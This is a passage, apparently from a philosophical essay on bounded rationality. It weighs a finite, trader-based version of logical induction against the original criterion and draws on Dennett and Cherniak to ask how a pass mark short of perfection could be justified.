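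The finite version loses the generality that made the original attractive. A logical inductor eventually learns every pattern that a polynomial-time program can generate, whereas a reasoner tested against 100 traders has to learn only the patterns those traders can detect. Someone also has to choose the traders, the stakes and the limit. Dennett asked what could justify any pass mark below perfection, and the same question applies to $1,090. If we follow Cherniak and let the subject's psychology decide, the traders for a person might look for a few common mistakes she can check for, such as giving rain and no rain probabilities that add up to more than one.
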